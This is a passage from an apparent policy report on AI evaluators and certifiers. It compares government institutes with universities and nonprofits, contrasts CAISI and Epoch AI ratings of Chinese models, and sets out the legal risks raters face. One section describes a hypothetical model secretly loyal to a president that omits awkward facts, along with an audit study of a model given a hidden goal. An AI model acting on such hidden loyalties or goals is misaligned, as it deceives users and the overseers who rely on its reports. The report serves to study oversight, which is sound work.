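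Governments still have an advantage in access to secret information. To test whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, an evaluator needs to know which steps usually defeat amateurs, and some of that information is classified. A nonprofit can hire chemists, but it doesn't have an intelligence service's information. The AI Security Institute describes this kind of knowledge as the special contribution of state evaluators, and adds that detailed work on threats often requires sensitive information about who might carry them out.

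Funding differs more between countries than between sectors. Britain's institute could pay METR's technical staff several times over, while the American institute had about enough money in 2024 to pay them once. Publicly funded institutes also depend on the next government budget rather than the next contract with a developer.

A rater that buys access like any other customer can publish what it likes about any company. Epoch AI lists scores for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their Chinese rivals together. CAISI has been more selective. In December 2024, under its old name, it published joint results with the British institute on OpenAI's o1. Since it was renamed in 2025, its reports on individual models appear to have covered only Chinese ones. NIST's list of them includes models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. This focus was a political instruction, as NIST says President Trump's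 AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China.

Government institutes are also more exposed to changes of government or political mood. When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security", the government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although an earlier statement of the institute's priorities had included AI's effects on individuals and society. A university department studying biased hiring software did not have to change its plans as a result.

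Universities can lose government funding too. In 2025 the US government froze more than $2 billion in research grants to Harvard, and a court later ruled the freeze unlawful. A rater that depended on such a grant could have run out of money before the ruling. A nonprofit with several private donors or a very large endowment is probably safest.

### Two ratings of the same Chinese models

CAISI and Epoch AI both rated Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025. CAISI tested it on hacking, software, science and mathematics. It called the model the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, an earlier Chinese model.

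On its Capabilities Index, which sets GPT-5 at 150, Epoch AI gave Kimi K2 Thinking 145.1 and DeepSeek V3.1 138.5. Kimi had therefore closed more than half of the gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5 in under three months. CAISI called the improvement modest, though most people wouldn't describe Epoch's result that way. The two testers may have run DeepSeek with different settings, and CAISI found the improvement especially small in hacking, so the results don't flatly contradict each other.

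On another point, CAISI rated Kimi more favorably than Epoch did. CAISI considered Kimi the best model in China, but Epoch's index doesn't support that view. Two Alibaba models, released in July and September 2025, scored 145.3 on the index, too close to Kimi's score to tell which model is better. If CAISI was trying to play down Kimi's success, it did so inconsistently.

#### How CAISI chose its tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro

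CAISI's (2026) report on DeepSeek V4 Pro gives much more detail. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five subjects and weighted each subject equally. The table compares V4 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

| Test | Weight | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 20% | 32% | 46% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 20% | 46% | 63% |
| Moving software between languages (PortBench) | 10% | 44% | 60% |
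| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 10% | 74% | 79% |
| Science olympiad and research questions | 10% | 74% | 72% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 10% | 90% | 91% |
| Three mathematics contests (average) | 20% | 96% | 94% |

V4 is well behind on the first three tests, which carry half the weight, and about level on the rest. CAISI combines these results into one score using item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. A lead of 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

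A tester who gave every benchmark equal weight, or left out hacking, would have placed V4 closer to the American models. But CAISI had good reasons for its choices. It committed to the tests before seeing the results, and the questions for PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 it used are not public. A government also has obvious reasons to care about hacking. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to make sure it had set the model up properly.

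CAISI also published results that favored DeepSeek, finding that V4 cost less to run than the closest American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. In its later report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI found that the model seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese models that anyone can download.

CAISI's framing is less even-handed. It writes that DeepSeek's own data put V4 about level with American models two months older, whereas CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. This contrast makes DeepSeek look boastful. But CAISI inferred the two-month gap from DeepSeek's test scores. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's technical paper, which says V4 trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". CAISI's disagreement with DeepSeek was therefore smaller than its summary suggests.

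#### Four months behind or eight?

CAISI's figure of eight months is close to Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. But Epoch AI also reports that the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months since January 2026. Many of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese, so this shorter gap seems inconsistent with the other two figures.

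Much of the difference comes from how one measures the lag. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, slightly more than GPT-5. GPT-5 had come out more than eight months earlier, so one can say that Kimi was eight months behind. But Kimi's score would have placed it among the best models in the world until Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so one can equally say that it was five months behind.

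Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* uses the second counting method, with a generous allowance for error. Epoch recalculates its index many times from randomly resampled test scores, and counts a downloadable model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it beats that leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. This allowance shortens the gap further. Neither method is wrong, but politicians will quote the eight-month figure to reassure voters or the four-month figure to alarm them.

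#### Unnamed American models

National interest shows most clearly in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the institutes published in July, a week after Moonshot released the model. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Shen (2026) noted in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name the American models.

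The report also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The report has no comparable result for the American models because the institutes tested those with safeguards off. That was the right way to measure the models' hacking ability, but a reader could easily conclude that American safeguards work and Chinese ones don't, a comparison the institutes did not make.

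The institutes called their work preliminary and said that Kimi K3's overall score rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. They also reported that the model took over a simulated company network from start to finish in one of ten attempts. Lutnick was less careful and cited the report as proof that the United States was still ahead. The results do support that claim for hacking, but cabinet ministers don't usually announce a winner when a nonprofit publishes a report.

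### Would the executive branch look for a bias towards itself?

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, in a 2026 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, describe a fault that government testers might prefer not to find. A developer could train a model to be secretly loyal to a president or another official. The model would behave normally most of the time but might leave awkward facts about that person out of a briefing or overlook them in a large volume of intelligence.

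Congressional staff already use the same commercial models as everyone else to summarise bills and draft memos. A model with a hidden loyalty to the president could therefore influence the people whose job is to oversee him.

CAISI and the NSA have good reason to look for a model's loyalty to China or to the company that built it. But they work for the president, and a president who benefits from a model's bias has no reason to order a search for it. He also has a lot of influence over developers. Four of them signed Pentagon contracts in 2025 worth up to $200 million each, and his administration controls chip exports and can bring antitrust cases. A company hoping for a contract might even guess what he would like and bias its model without being asked.

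There is no public evidence that anyone has built such a model. But administrations of both parties have pressed technology companies on political content. Dillingham and colleagues cite the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies over posts it considered misinformation. A federal appeals court called this coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling without deciding that question. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only AI models free of what he considered ideological bias. The order concerns stated political slant, which is very different from a secret loyalty, but it shows that a president can use purchasing to influence how models talk about politics.

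The executive branch is less united than the argument implies. A new president from the other party would gladly expose a model loyal to the previous president. But this safeguard is limited, because developers replace their models within months, and that model might be out of use by the time the new president takes office.

CAISI publishes some of the executive branch's evaluations, so Dillingham and colleagues are too sweeping when they write that those evaluations are classified. But the published reports measure skills, safeguards and foreign influence, so they don't weaken the main point.

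The essay proposes that Congress create its own technical team, with legal authority to test the models that the government uses. Until then, it recommends that independent researchers test the versions on public sale, but an experiment it cites casts doubt on this plan. Researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams of auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data, and the team that could only ask it questions failed. A university with an ordinary account would have the same access as the team that failed.

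Defenders of government testing can reply that only a state can force a developer to hand over weights and training data, and that only a state can protect them properly. The EU has the power to compel disclosure, but CAISI and the British institute have to ask developers for access. If Congress passed a law to compel it, it could give the power to a body of its own as easily as to the Commerce Department. So the need for compulsion is a good argument for a public evaluator, but it doesn't show that the evaluator should work for the president.

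The second half is stronger, given METR's two security near-misses in 2026. But auditors can work on the developer's premises whoever employs them.

### Working together

Government institutes rely on universities and nonprofits for many of their tests. Carnegie Mellon University built the benchmark of 41 tasks that the British and American institutes used on Kimi K3. For DeepSeek V4, CAISI took its hacking challenges from a platform developed at Arizona State University and its abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. The British institute, in turn, gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, which CAISI also used on DeepSeek V4.

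The Kimi K3 test shows why this arrangement suits both sides. Carnegie Mellon had the expertise to design the benchmark but could not have required American developers to switch off their safeguards. The institutes already had models with the safeguards off, and they could start work within days because they did not have to write the benchmark themselves.

CAISI also has formal research agreements with outside bodies, including the nonprofit OpenMined and the company Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first result of the Scale agreement, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject, and Scale tested about 30 leading models on the questions, which it kept private. The best model answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they had identified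 a question as possibly dangerous.

Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so a company partly owned by one developer is writing a test that the government may use on every developer's models. The government could reduce this conflict of interest by asking a university to check the questions and running the official tests itself.

Liu suggests a closer arrangement for the NSA's classified benchmark, in which the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and the right staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they depend on the Defense Department for money rather than on developers. They would be good at catching the NSA's mistakes in a hacking test, but their dependence on the department would leave them badly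 placed to look for a model's loyalty to the president.

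## What legal risks do raters and certifiers run?

Congress lets people sue the US government for some wrongs but not for libel, so CAISI can publish an unflattering report on a developer with little legal risk. Private raters don't have this protection. A developer can object to how they tested its model or what they wrote about it, and a member of the public who relied on their certificate can sue if it turns out to be wrong.

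### Testing against the developer's rules

Anyone who uses a leading model through an account accepts the developer's terms of service. These typically forbid much of what a safety test involves, such as asking for weapons instructions or trying to get around the safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of this work. A developer could respond by closing the tester's account or suing.

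No developer appears to have sued an outsider simply for testing a model's safety, though OpenAI did accuse the *New York Times* of hacking when the newspaper used outputs from its own prompts in a copyright case. Account suspensions are more common. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was documenting how closely its images resembled copyrighted ones, and gave no warning or reason. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard for him to open new accounts.

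This evidence is informal and comes from the experiences of the paper's 23 contributors and their colleagues. The contributors admit that their sample leaves out anyone too worried to start, and they say OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. But a suspension would hurt a rater more than an ordinary customer, because a rater that loses its account can't update its scores.

#### Computer crime and digital locks

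The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, bans using a computer without authorisation or beyond what the authorisation allows. Developers can sue under it, and prosecutors can bring charges. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people who are allowed to use a system don't break the law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who asks a chatbot a forbidden question is therefore probably safe, but someone who returns after a ban is at greater risk. In 2016 a federal appeals court found that Power Ventures had broken the law by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

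Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a developer from suing, and it may not cover much of what AI raters do. Checking whether a hiring model marks women down, for example, is not a search for security flaws. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, says the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

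Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Harley Geiger, a lawyer who coordinates the Hacking Policy Council, wants the law to explicitly protect third-party AI evaluations. He also said that examples of abandoned research would help him make the case, which suggests he didn't have many.

A different law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, bans breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. AI researchers sought one without success in October 2024. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes a Copyright Office official as saying of their research that "it simply is not within the scope of 1201".

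That refusal was partly good news for researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports the Office's conclusion that researchers don't break section 1201 just by using jailbreak prompts, evading request limits, or opening a new account after a ban. They could still break it by defeating encryption to study a model for bias. And a new account that is legal under section 1201 might still violate the computer-crime law, under which Power Ventures was held liable.

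The U.S. Copyright Office has begun the next round of exemption reviews and intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*), so the exemption for good-faith security research should survive. The Office has also opened ten classes of new or contested exemptions to comment, with the first comments due by 7 December 2026. Gayed (2026) describes six of the ten in an investor newsletter, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*. They cover subjects such as captions, smart televisions and video games, and none concerns AI testing.

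AI researchers currently have no exemption of their own from the ban on breaking digital locks, and the next set of exemptions won't take effect until October 2027. Most raters are unaffected because they never break these locks.

Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten state bills on advanced AI and found that none includes a safe harbour for security researchers who use AI in their work.

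### What a safe harbour would promise

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two commitments, one of which is legal. The developer would promise not to sue good-faith researchers, would treat their work as authorised under the computer-crime law, and would waive any terms of service that forbid it. If somebody else sued a researcher, the developer would say publicly that the research had been in good faith.

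The other commitment covers researchers' accounts, since a promise not to sue is of little use to a researcher who can't log in. The developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise these accounts, let suspended researchers appeal, and restore access if the research turned out to be legitimate. It also could not restrict research for being against its own interests.

In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, stay away from other people's data, and keep dangerous details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

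The proposal protects only people who can show afterwards that they followed the rules, so someone who used a jailbreak to plan an attack would get no protection by claiming to be a researcher. It is harder to settle who should judge whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved "sole discretion" to decide this, so a researcher can't rely much on their promises of protection, which they could withdraw after reading her results.

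Longpre and colleagues propose letting universities and nonprofits approve researchers instead, with the approving organisation responsible for any misuse of the access it grants. This would reduce favouritism, but it would move much of the risk to the university, which might then approve very few people.

No developer can promise testers immunity from prosecution. This matters most for tests that might produce sexual images of children, because creating such images can be a crime even for research. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers check whether models can produce them, which seems better than relying on prosecutors' discretion.

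#### What developers have adopted

OpenAI widened its existing safe harbour to cover "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though the exact scope of the protection remained unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates then signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for safe harbours, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which also endorsed the idea.

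In January 2026 HackerOne launched a standard version that any company can adopt. Johnson reports that participating companies promise not to sue over authorised research and to support researchers if somebody else sues. OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control. OpenAI selects the members of its own network of testers. Anthropic's disclosure policy defines good-faith research as looking for reportable vulnerabilities and asks researchers to agree on when to publish. These terms are reasonable for a flaw that exposes customers' data, but they are poorly suited to a rater who wants to publish forty models' scores on the same day.

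The parties to the deeper audits that now happen inside companies can write legal protections into the contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends agreeing on these before the work starts. Brundage and colleagues say developers could also promise publicly not to retaliate against outsiders, without waiting for a law. Much like Longpre's group, they want protection to depend on following stated rules.

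### Publishing a bad grade

A developer that dislikes its grade could sue for defamation, which concerns its reputation, or for product disparagement, which concerns its products. In the United States it would have to prove that the rater stated something false as a fact. A famous company suing for defamation must also prove that the rater knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. Courts call this "actual malice", though it doesn't require spite. A small start-up might only have to prove that the rater was careless. Disparagement claims usually require proof of lost sales, and often proof that the rater knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

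The leading case on product reviews began in 1970, when *Consumer Reports* wrote that instruments heard through Bose's new loudspeakers tended to "wander about the room". Bose sued the magazine's publisher, Consumers Union. The trial judge decided that the sound had moved only along the wall between the speakers and that the engineer who reviewed them must have known the difference. He awarded Bose about $115,000.

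Bose lost on appeal, and the Supreme Court affirmed in *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984). The majority thought the engineer had chosen his words badly rather than lied. It also required appeals judges to examine the evidence of actual malice for themselves. Consumers Union's victory came 14 years after it published the review. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the actual malice rule applies to product disparagement, so the case protects reviewers somewhat less than people tend to think.

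#### Why a grade is safer than a claim

A rater who writes that a chatbot encourages teenagers to hurt themselves is making a claim of fact, which the developer could try to prove false. It would be safer to write, "We give this chatbot a D for teenage safety. It gave harmful advice in 14 of 200 test conversations, which we publish here with our marking rules." The D is a judgement that readers can compare with the evidence, but it can't be proved wrong. The figure of 14 is still a claim of fact, but the rater can defend it by producing the conversations.

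A D grade with no explanation is riskier, because readers may assume the rater has damning evidence it hasn't shown them. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court held that a statement labeled as opinion can still be defamatory if it implies false facts.

Courts have been fairly lenient toward raters. ZL Technologies, a software company, sued the research firm Gartner over a low position in Gartner's ranking of email archiving products. The courts dismissed the case because the ranking was opinion.

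Disclosing a method helps a rater only if the rater followed it. In 1988 Consumers Union rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road car, "Not Acceptable" because it tipped in a test of sudden turns. Suzuki sued, saying the car had passed the usual course many times before the testers altered it. An appeals court thought a jury could reasonably find that Consumers Union had rigged the test, and the case settled in 2004. An AI rater could face a similar lawsuit if it added harder questions after a model passed and didn't tell readers.

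Showing developers their draft scores, as the Transparency Index does, also helps because they can point out mistakes before publication. But a rater that ignores a well-founded correction gives the developer its best evidence of recklessness. This risk is greater for a live leaderboard, which publishes its scores again with every update.

Raters can have less protection in foreign courts. In England, a rater has to prove that a damaging statement was true or rely on another defence, such as honest opinion. A company that sues must show that the statement caused, or was likely to cause, serious financial loss. English law also gives some protection to peer-reviewed articles in academic journals. This helps universities more than advocacy groups, though few AI ratings appear in journals while the models are still on sale.

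#### X against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

A company that can't easily win a defamation case may sue over its terms of service instead. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, collected posts from Elon Musk's social network, X, and reported that the company was leaving hateful ones online. X sued in July 2023, mainly alleging that CCDH had broken its terms by collecting data automatically. It sought compensation for the revenue it lost when advertisers left, but didn't claim that the reports were defamatory.

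A federal judge in California dismissed X's lawsuit against CCDH in March 2024, concluding that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*). The advertisers had left because of what CCDH wrote, so in his view X couldn't recover the lost revenue without meeting the constitutional standards for defamation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* says the Institute and other civil liberties groups had filed a brief opposing the use of contract claims to punish criticism.

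X appealed, and the appeals court does not appear to have overturned the ruling. The ruling is somewhat reassuring for AI raters, who also break terms of service to gather evidence. But a trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts, and California has an unusually strong law against lawsuits meant to silence critics. The ruling also wouldn't stop a developer from closing a rater's account.

Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog that also criticised X, has fared worse. X has sued it in several countries. A California judge ordered X to stop its Irish lawsuit, but an appeals court lifted that order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for the dispute to be moved to California, according to Varona (2025), in *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that Media Matters had run up about $15 million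 in legal fees fighting Musk and various government officials. Most AI raters would have to close long before their fees reached that amount, even if they were certain to win.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

A developer can impose serious expense on a nonprofit without suing it. In 2025, while defending a lawsuit brought by Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. The nonprofits told NBC News that the demands were too broad and looked like intimidation (*OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*, 2025).

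Two of the recipients were Encode, a youth organisation whose leader sits on the Future of Life Institute's grading panel, and the Midas Project, a small group that monitors whether AI companies keep their promises. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas on Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, one for Encode and one for him personally. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor his group had spoken to, according to Futurism.

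Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described the subpoenas as a normal part of the Musk case. In The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he said that Encode had supported Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to find out whether competitors were behind its critics. He also said it was standard for a sheriff to deliver the papers. The LessWrong commentary *OpenAI #15* quotes him as saying he included Johnston because Johnston had backed Musk's opposition to OpenAI's restructuring.

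A company in a lawsuit can reasonably ask whether its opponent is paying its critics. But the Midas Project could have answered that question in one sentence, without listing the journalists and politicians it had talked to. OpenAI's intentions are hard to establish from outside, but a small nonprofit's legal bill is much the same whether the company wants to frighten it or its lawyers are just being thorough.

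If a group must review 20,000 possibly relevant emails to answer a legal demand, and a lawyer who charges $400 an hour can check 100 an hour, the review costs $80,000. In federal cases, the group can object in writing, usually within 14 days, and the other side must then persuade a judge to enforce the demand. Objecting is much cheaper than complying, but the group still needs a lawyer quickly.

Johnston has also said that insurers refused to cover the Midas Project after the subpoena. That may be the most serious consequence for a rater, because without insurance it has to think much harder before publishing its next report.

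Raters with deep access could also be forced to disclose what they learned. If a family sued OpenAI, the family's lawyers might demand the notes that Apollo or METR took inside the company. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators and developers agree in advance how to handle legally compelled disclosures. Their contract can specify who must notify whom and who pays the legal fees, though it can't override a court order.

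### When a certificate is wrong

Certifiers face legal risk from developers that think a rating is too harsh, and also from members of the public who relied on a rating that was too generous.

Zayda Hanberry bought shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping seal, slipped in them on a vinyl floor and was hurt. Good Housekeeping's publisher, Hearst, told readers it had satisfied itself that the products advertised in the magazine were good. Hanberry argued that Hearst had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly.

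In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court allowed a woman injured while wearing shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping seal to sue the magazine's publisher, Hearst, for negligent misrepresentation, although she had bought nothing from Hearst. The magazine had presented itself as an independent expert, used its seal to encourage people to buy the shoes, and profited from the seal. The court refused to apply strict liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. It did not decide whether Hearst had been careless.

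Hearst argued that its seal was only an opinion. The court replied that people can be liable for an opinion when they claim to know more than the person relying on it. Calling a grade an opinion helps a certifier against an angry developer but may not protect it from an injured customer, since a certificate is worth having mainly because the certifier knows more than the customer.

Authors and publishers of general information have usually done better in court than certifiers. Two people who became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia lost their case against its publisher in 1991, when a federal appeals court found that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. An AI leaderboard that reports test scores is closer to the encyclopedia, while a seal on a model's packaging is closer to Hearst's Good Housekeeping seal. But a rater can't rely too heavily on the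 encyclopedia case, because the rater ran the tests itself, whereas the publisher hadn't written the book.

Physical injury also makes a claim easier. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), investors in a failed computer company sued its auditor. California's highest court decided that people other than the client generally can't sue an auditor for carelessness, unless the auditor negligently made a false statement that it intended them to rely on. A business that lost money because a certified model wrote bad code might therefore have a weaker case than a person the model injured.

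Regulators can act against certifiers as well. TRUSTe sold seals to websites with good privacy practices. In 2014 it agreed to pay $200,000 after the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised. The Commission generally has no such authority over genuine nonprofits, but private plaintiffs can sue them.

#### The breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved PIP's quality system under EU rules and inspected it regularly. It announced its visits beforehand, and PIP hid the evidence. After the French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, PIP went bankrupt. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received its implants, and many sued TÜV Rheinland, which could still pay damages.

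One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued in the German courts that the certifier would have found the fraud if it had read PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier under these rules had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine business records. But if it had evidence that the implants might not meet the requirements, it had to do everything necessary to find out. National law would determine whether patients could claim compensation, and Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim.

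French courts disagreed with one another for years. In 2021 the Paris appeals court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent and that some of the women were entitled to compensation, and litigation continued. A certifier that does the same inspection in several countries can therefore be liable in only some of them.

For an AI auditor, the equivalent of PIP's invoices might be the logs showing what data a developer used to train a model. Under the Court of Justice's reasoning, an auditor might not be liable for failing to read the logs if her standard didn't require it, but she would have to investigate if an engineer mentioned that some were missing. It would be much better for the standard to require her to read them, and the certifier would then at least know what the courts expected of it.

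### A university certifies a chatbot for teenagers

In a hypothetical case, a private university in California tests a chatbot and certifies it as safe for ages 13 to 17. The developer displays the university's seal in its app. Eight months later, a 15-year-old boy kills himself after long conversations in which the chatbot discussed methods with him. His parents sue both the developer and the university.

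Under *Hanberry*, the parents would have a decent argument that the university owed them reasonable care, since it put its name on a seal that parents would see. They would also have to show that they relied on the seal. If the boy's mother chose this app over another because of the seal, the claim is fairly strong. If the boy downloaded the app himself and nobody in the family noticed the seal, the claim is much weaker, though his parents might argue that his school recommended the app because of the seal.

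The case would probably depend most on how the university had tested the chatbot. Suppose it sent 2,000 single messages and every reply was acceptable. OpenAI said publicly in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Any expert hired by the family would ask why a university certifying a product for teenagers hadn't tested long conversations, and the university would have trouble giving a good answer. If it had run hundreds of long conversations with advice from psychiatrists, and the chatbot had passed them all, it could reply that a careful certifier can still be wrong.

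The family would also have to connect the bad test to the death. The university might argue that the developer had replaced the model since the test. That defence is strong if the certificate named one version and expired when the developer changed it, but weak if the university let the seal stay in the app all year.

Suppose the family wins $20 million, including $2 million for financial losses, and the jury assigns 90% of the blame to the developer and 10% to the university. The university's share is $2 million. But in California, any defendant may have to pay all of the financial losses if the others can't. If the developer went bankrupt, as PIP did, the university would owe the full $2 million for financial losses plus 10% of the other $18 million, or $3.8 million in total. Certifying a struggling start-up is therefore riskier than certifying a rich company, even if their chatbots are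 equally safe.

No court appears to have decided a case like this. A judge would probably let the claim proceed if the mother had seen the seal, but the family would then find it hard to prove that better tests would have saved their son. The university would have to pay its lawyers whatever the outcome.

A certifier could reduce its legal risk by making narrower claims. "Version 4.1 gave harmful advice in 3 of 2,000 conversations of up to 200 messages" is much safer to publish than "safe for teenagers". But parents want to know whether the chatbot is safe for their child, and few will read such a specific finding.

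### Universities and small nonprofits

As an invented example, suppose that each certificate has a 1% chance of leading to a lawsuit that costs $1 million to defend, and that one lawsuit in ten ends with a $10 million payment. The expected cost is $20,000 per certificate. A certifier that issued 20 certificates a year would have to set aside $400,000 annually, and each year's certificates would have about an 18% chance of leading to at least one lawsuit. A large university could survive a $10 million payment, but a nonprofit with $2 million in the bank could afford to defend itself only once and would go bankrupt if it lost.

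Universities have staff lawyers who can answer a subpoena or a threatening letter the same day. But those lawyers work for the university, not the researcher, and may advise against publishing. A small nonprofit has to find outside lawyers, sometimes ones who will work for free, but its director can decide alone to publish.

Large universities usually have substantial insurance or set aside their own money for claims. They also generally cover the legal costs of employees who are sued for doing their jobs. Students and visiting researchers often do much of the testing but may not have this protection. A policy written for research may not cover selling certificates, so a laboratory should check before it issues its first one. A nonprofit can promise its staff the same protection, but it can pay only as much as its funds and insurance allow.

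Commercial testing laboratories often require manufacturers to agree to pay if a customer sues the laboratory. An AI certifier could require the same of developers. This would threaten its independence less than it might seem to, as long as the developer couldn't withdraw the promise after a bad report. The agreement wouldn't protect the certifier if the developer itself sued.

States limit when and for how much people can sue public universities such as Berkeley, and California law also protects public bodies from some claims over certificates that a statute authorises them to grant or refuse. But anyone, including a developer, can use public-records laws to request emails from a public university's researchers. These laws exempt things like trade secrets, but someone has to read the emails to apply the exemptions. Developers may therefore hesitate to share confidential material with a public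 university. Private universities like Stanford and most nonprofits don't have to answer such requests.

Universities are also more cautious, because a fight over one laboratory can affect the whole institution. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied false information online, faced lawsuits and a congressional investigation. In June 2024 the newsletter Platformer reported that the university was winding it down after spending millions of dollars on legal costs. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the centre, but several of its best-known staff had left. The episode might make university leaders reluctant to certify products such as chatbots for teenagers.

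A university could put its certification work into a separate nonprofit company, so that a plaintiff who won in court could usually collect only from that company. But the company would then need its own lawyers, insurance and savings. Apart from its better-known name, it would be in much the same position as any other small nonprofit.

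## What do the new audit laws ask of certifiers, and could a university qualify?

California is setting up a system for approving AI auditors, but its two new laws don't require any developer to hire an auditor. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028, but it has no system for approving auditors. Neither state's law provides for certifying that a model is safe. A university laboratory could probably qualify as an auditor in both states, but it might not be able to audit the developer it knows best.

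### California's independent verification organisations

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 deals with independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors that the state designates for their expertise in assessing AI risks. A California State Senate press release describes the scheme as voluntary, and a developer can release a model in California without consulting an IVO.

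The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide what applicants must submit, which criteria they must meet, and when they can lose their designation. Applicants will have to describe their qualifications and the tests and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest, and depend operationally on the company they assess. An independent verification organization may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result.

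California's law sets a January 2028 deadline for the rules but no date for designating the first IVO. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) incorrectly reported that the state must certify IVOs by January 2028.

Universities can apply. SB 813's definition of an AI auditor expressly includes academic institutions and nonprofits, as it did in the drafts. AB 1405's definition lists only "a person, partnership, or corporation", which is careless drafting for a companion law signed on the same day. The omission probably doesn't matter much, because most nonprofits and private universities are corporations, and so is the governing body of the University of California.

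#### The missing standards

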